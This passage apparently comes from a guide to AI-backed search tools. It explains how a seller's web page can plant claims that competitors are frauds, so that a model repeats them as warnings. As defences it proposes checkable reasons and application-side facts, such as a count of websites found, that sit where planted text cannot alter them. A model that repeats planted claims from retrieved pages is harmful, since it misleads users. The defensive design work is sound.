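Warnings usually deserve more weight than reassurances, because a promoter gains nothing from a warning about his own page. But he might gain from a warning about his competitors. His page could claim that every other seller of a product is a fraud, and the model could repeat this as a warning. Readers should therefore look for a reason they can check. They can easily test the statement that no health agency mentions Ulvexa by searching an agency's website, but "this source seems unreliable" gives them nothing to test.

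The application can supply some of these facts itself, as with the notices in the previous section. For example, its code could count the websites the search returned and display "1 website found" outside the model's answer, where planted text can't alter it.
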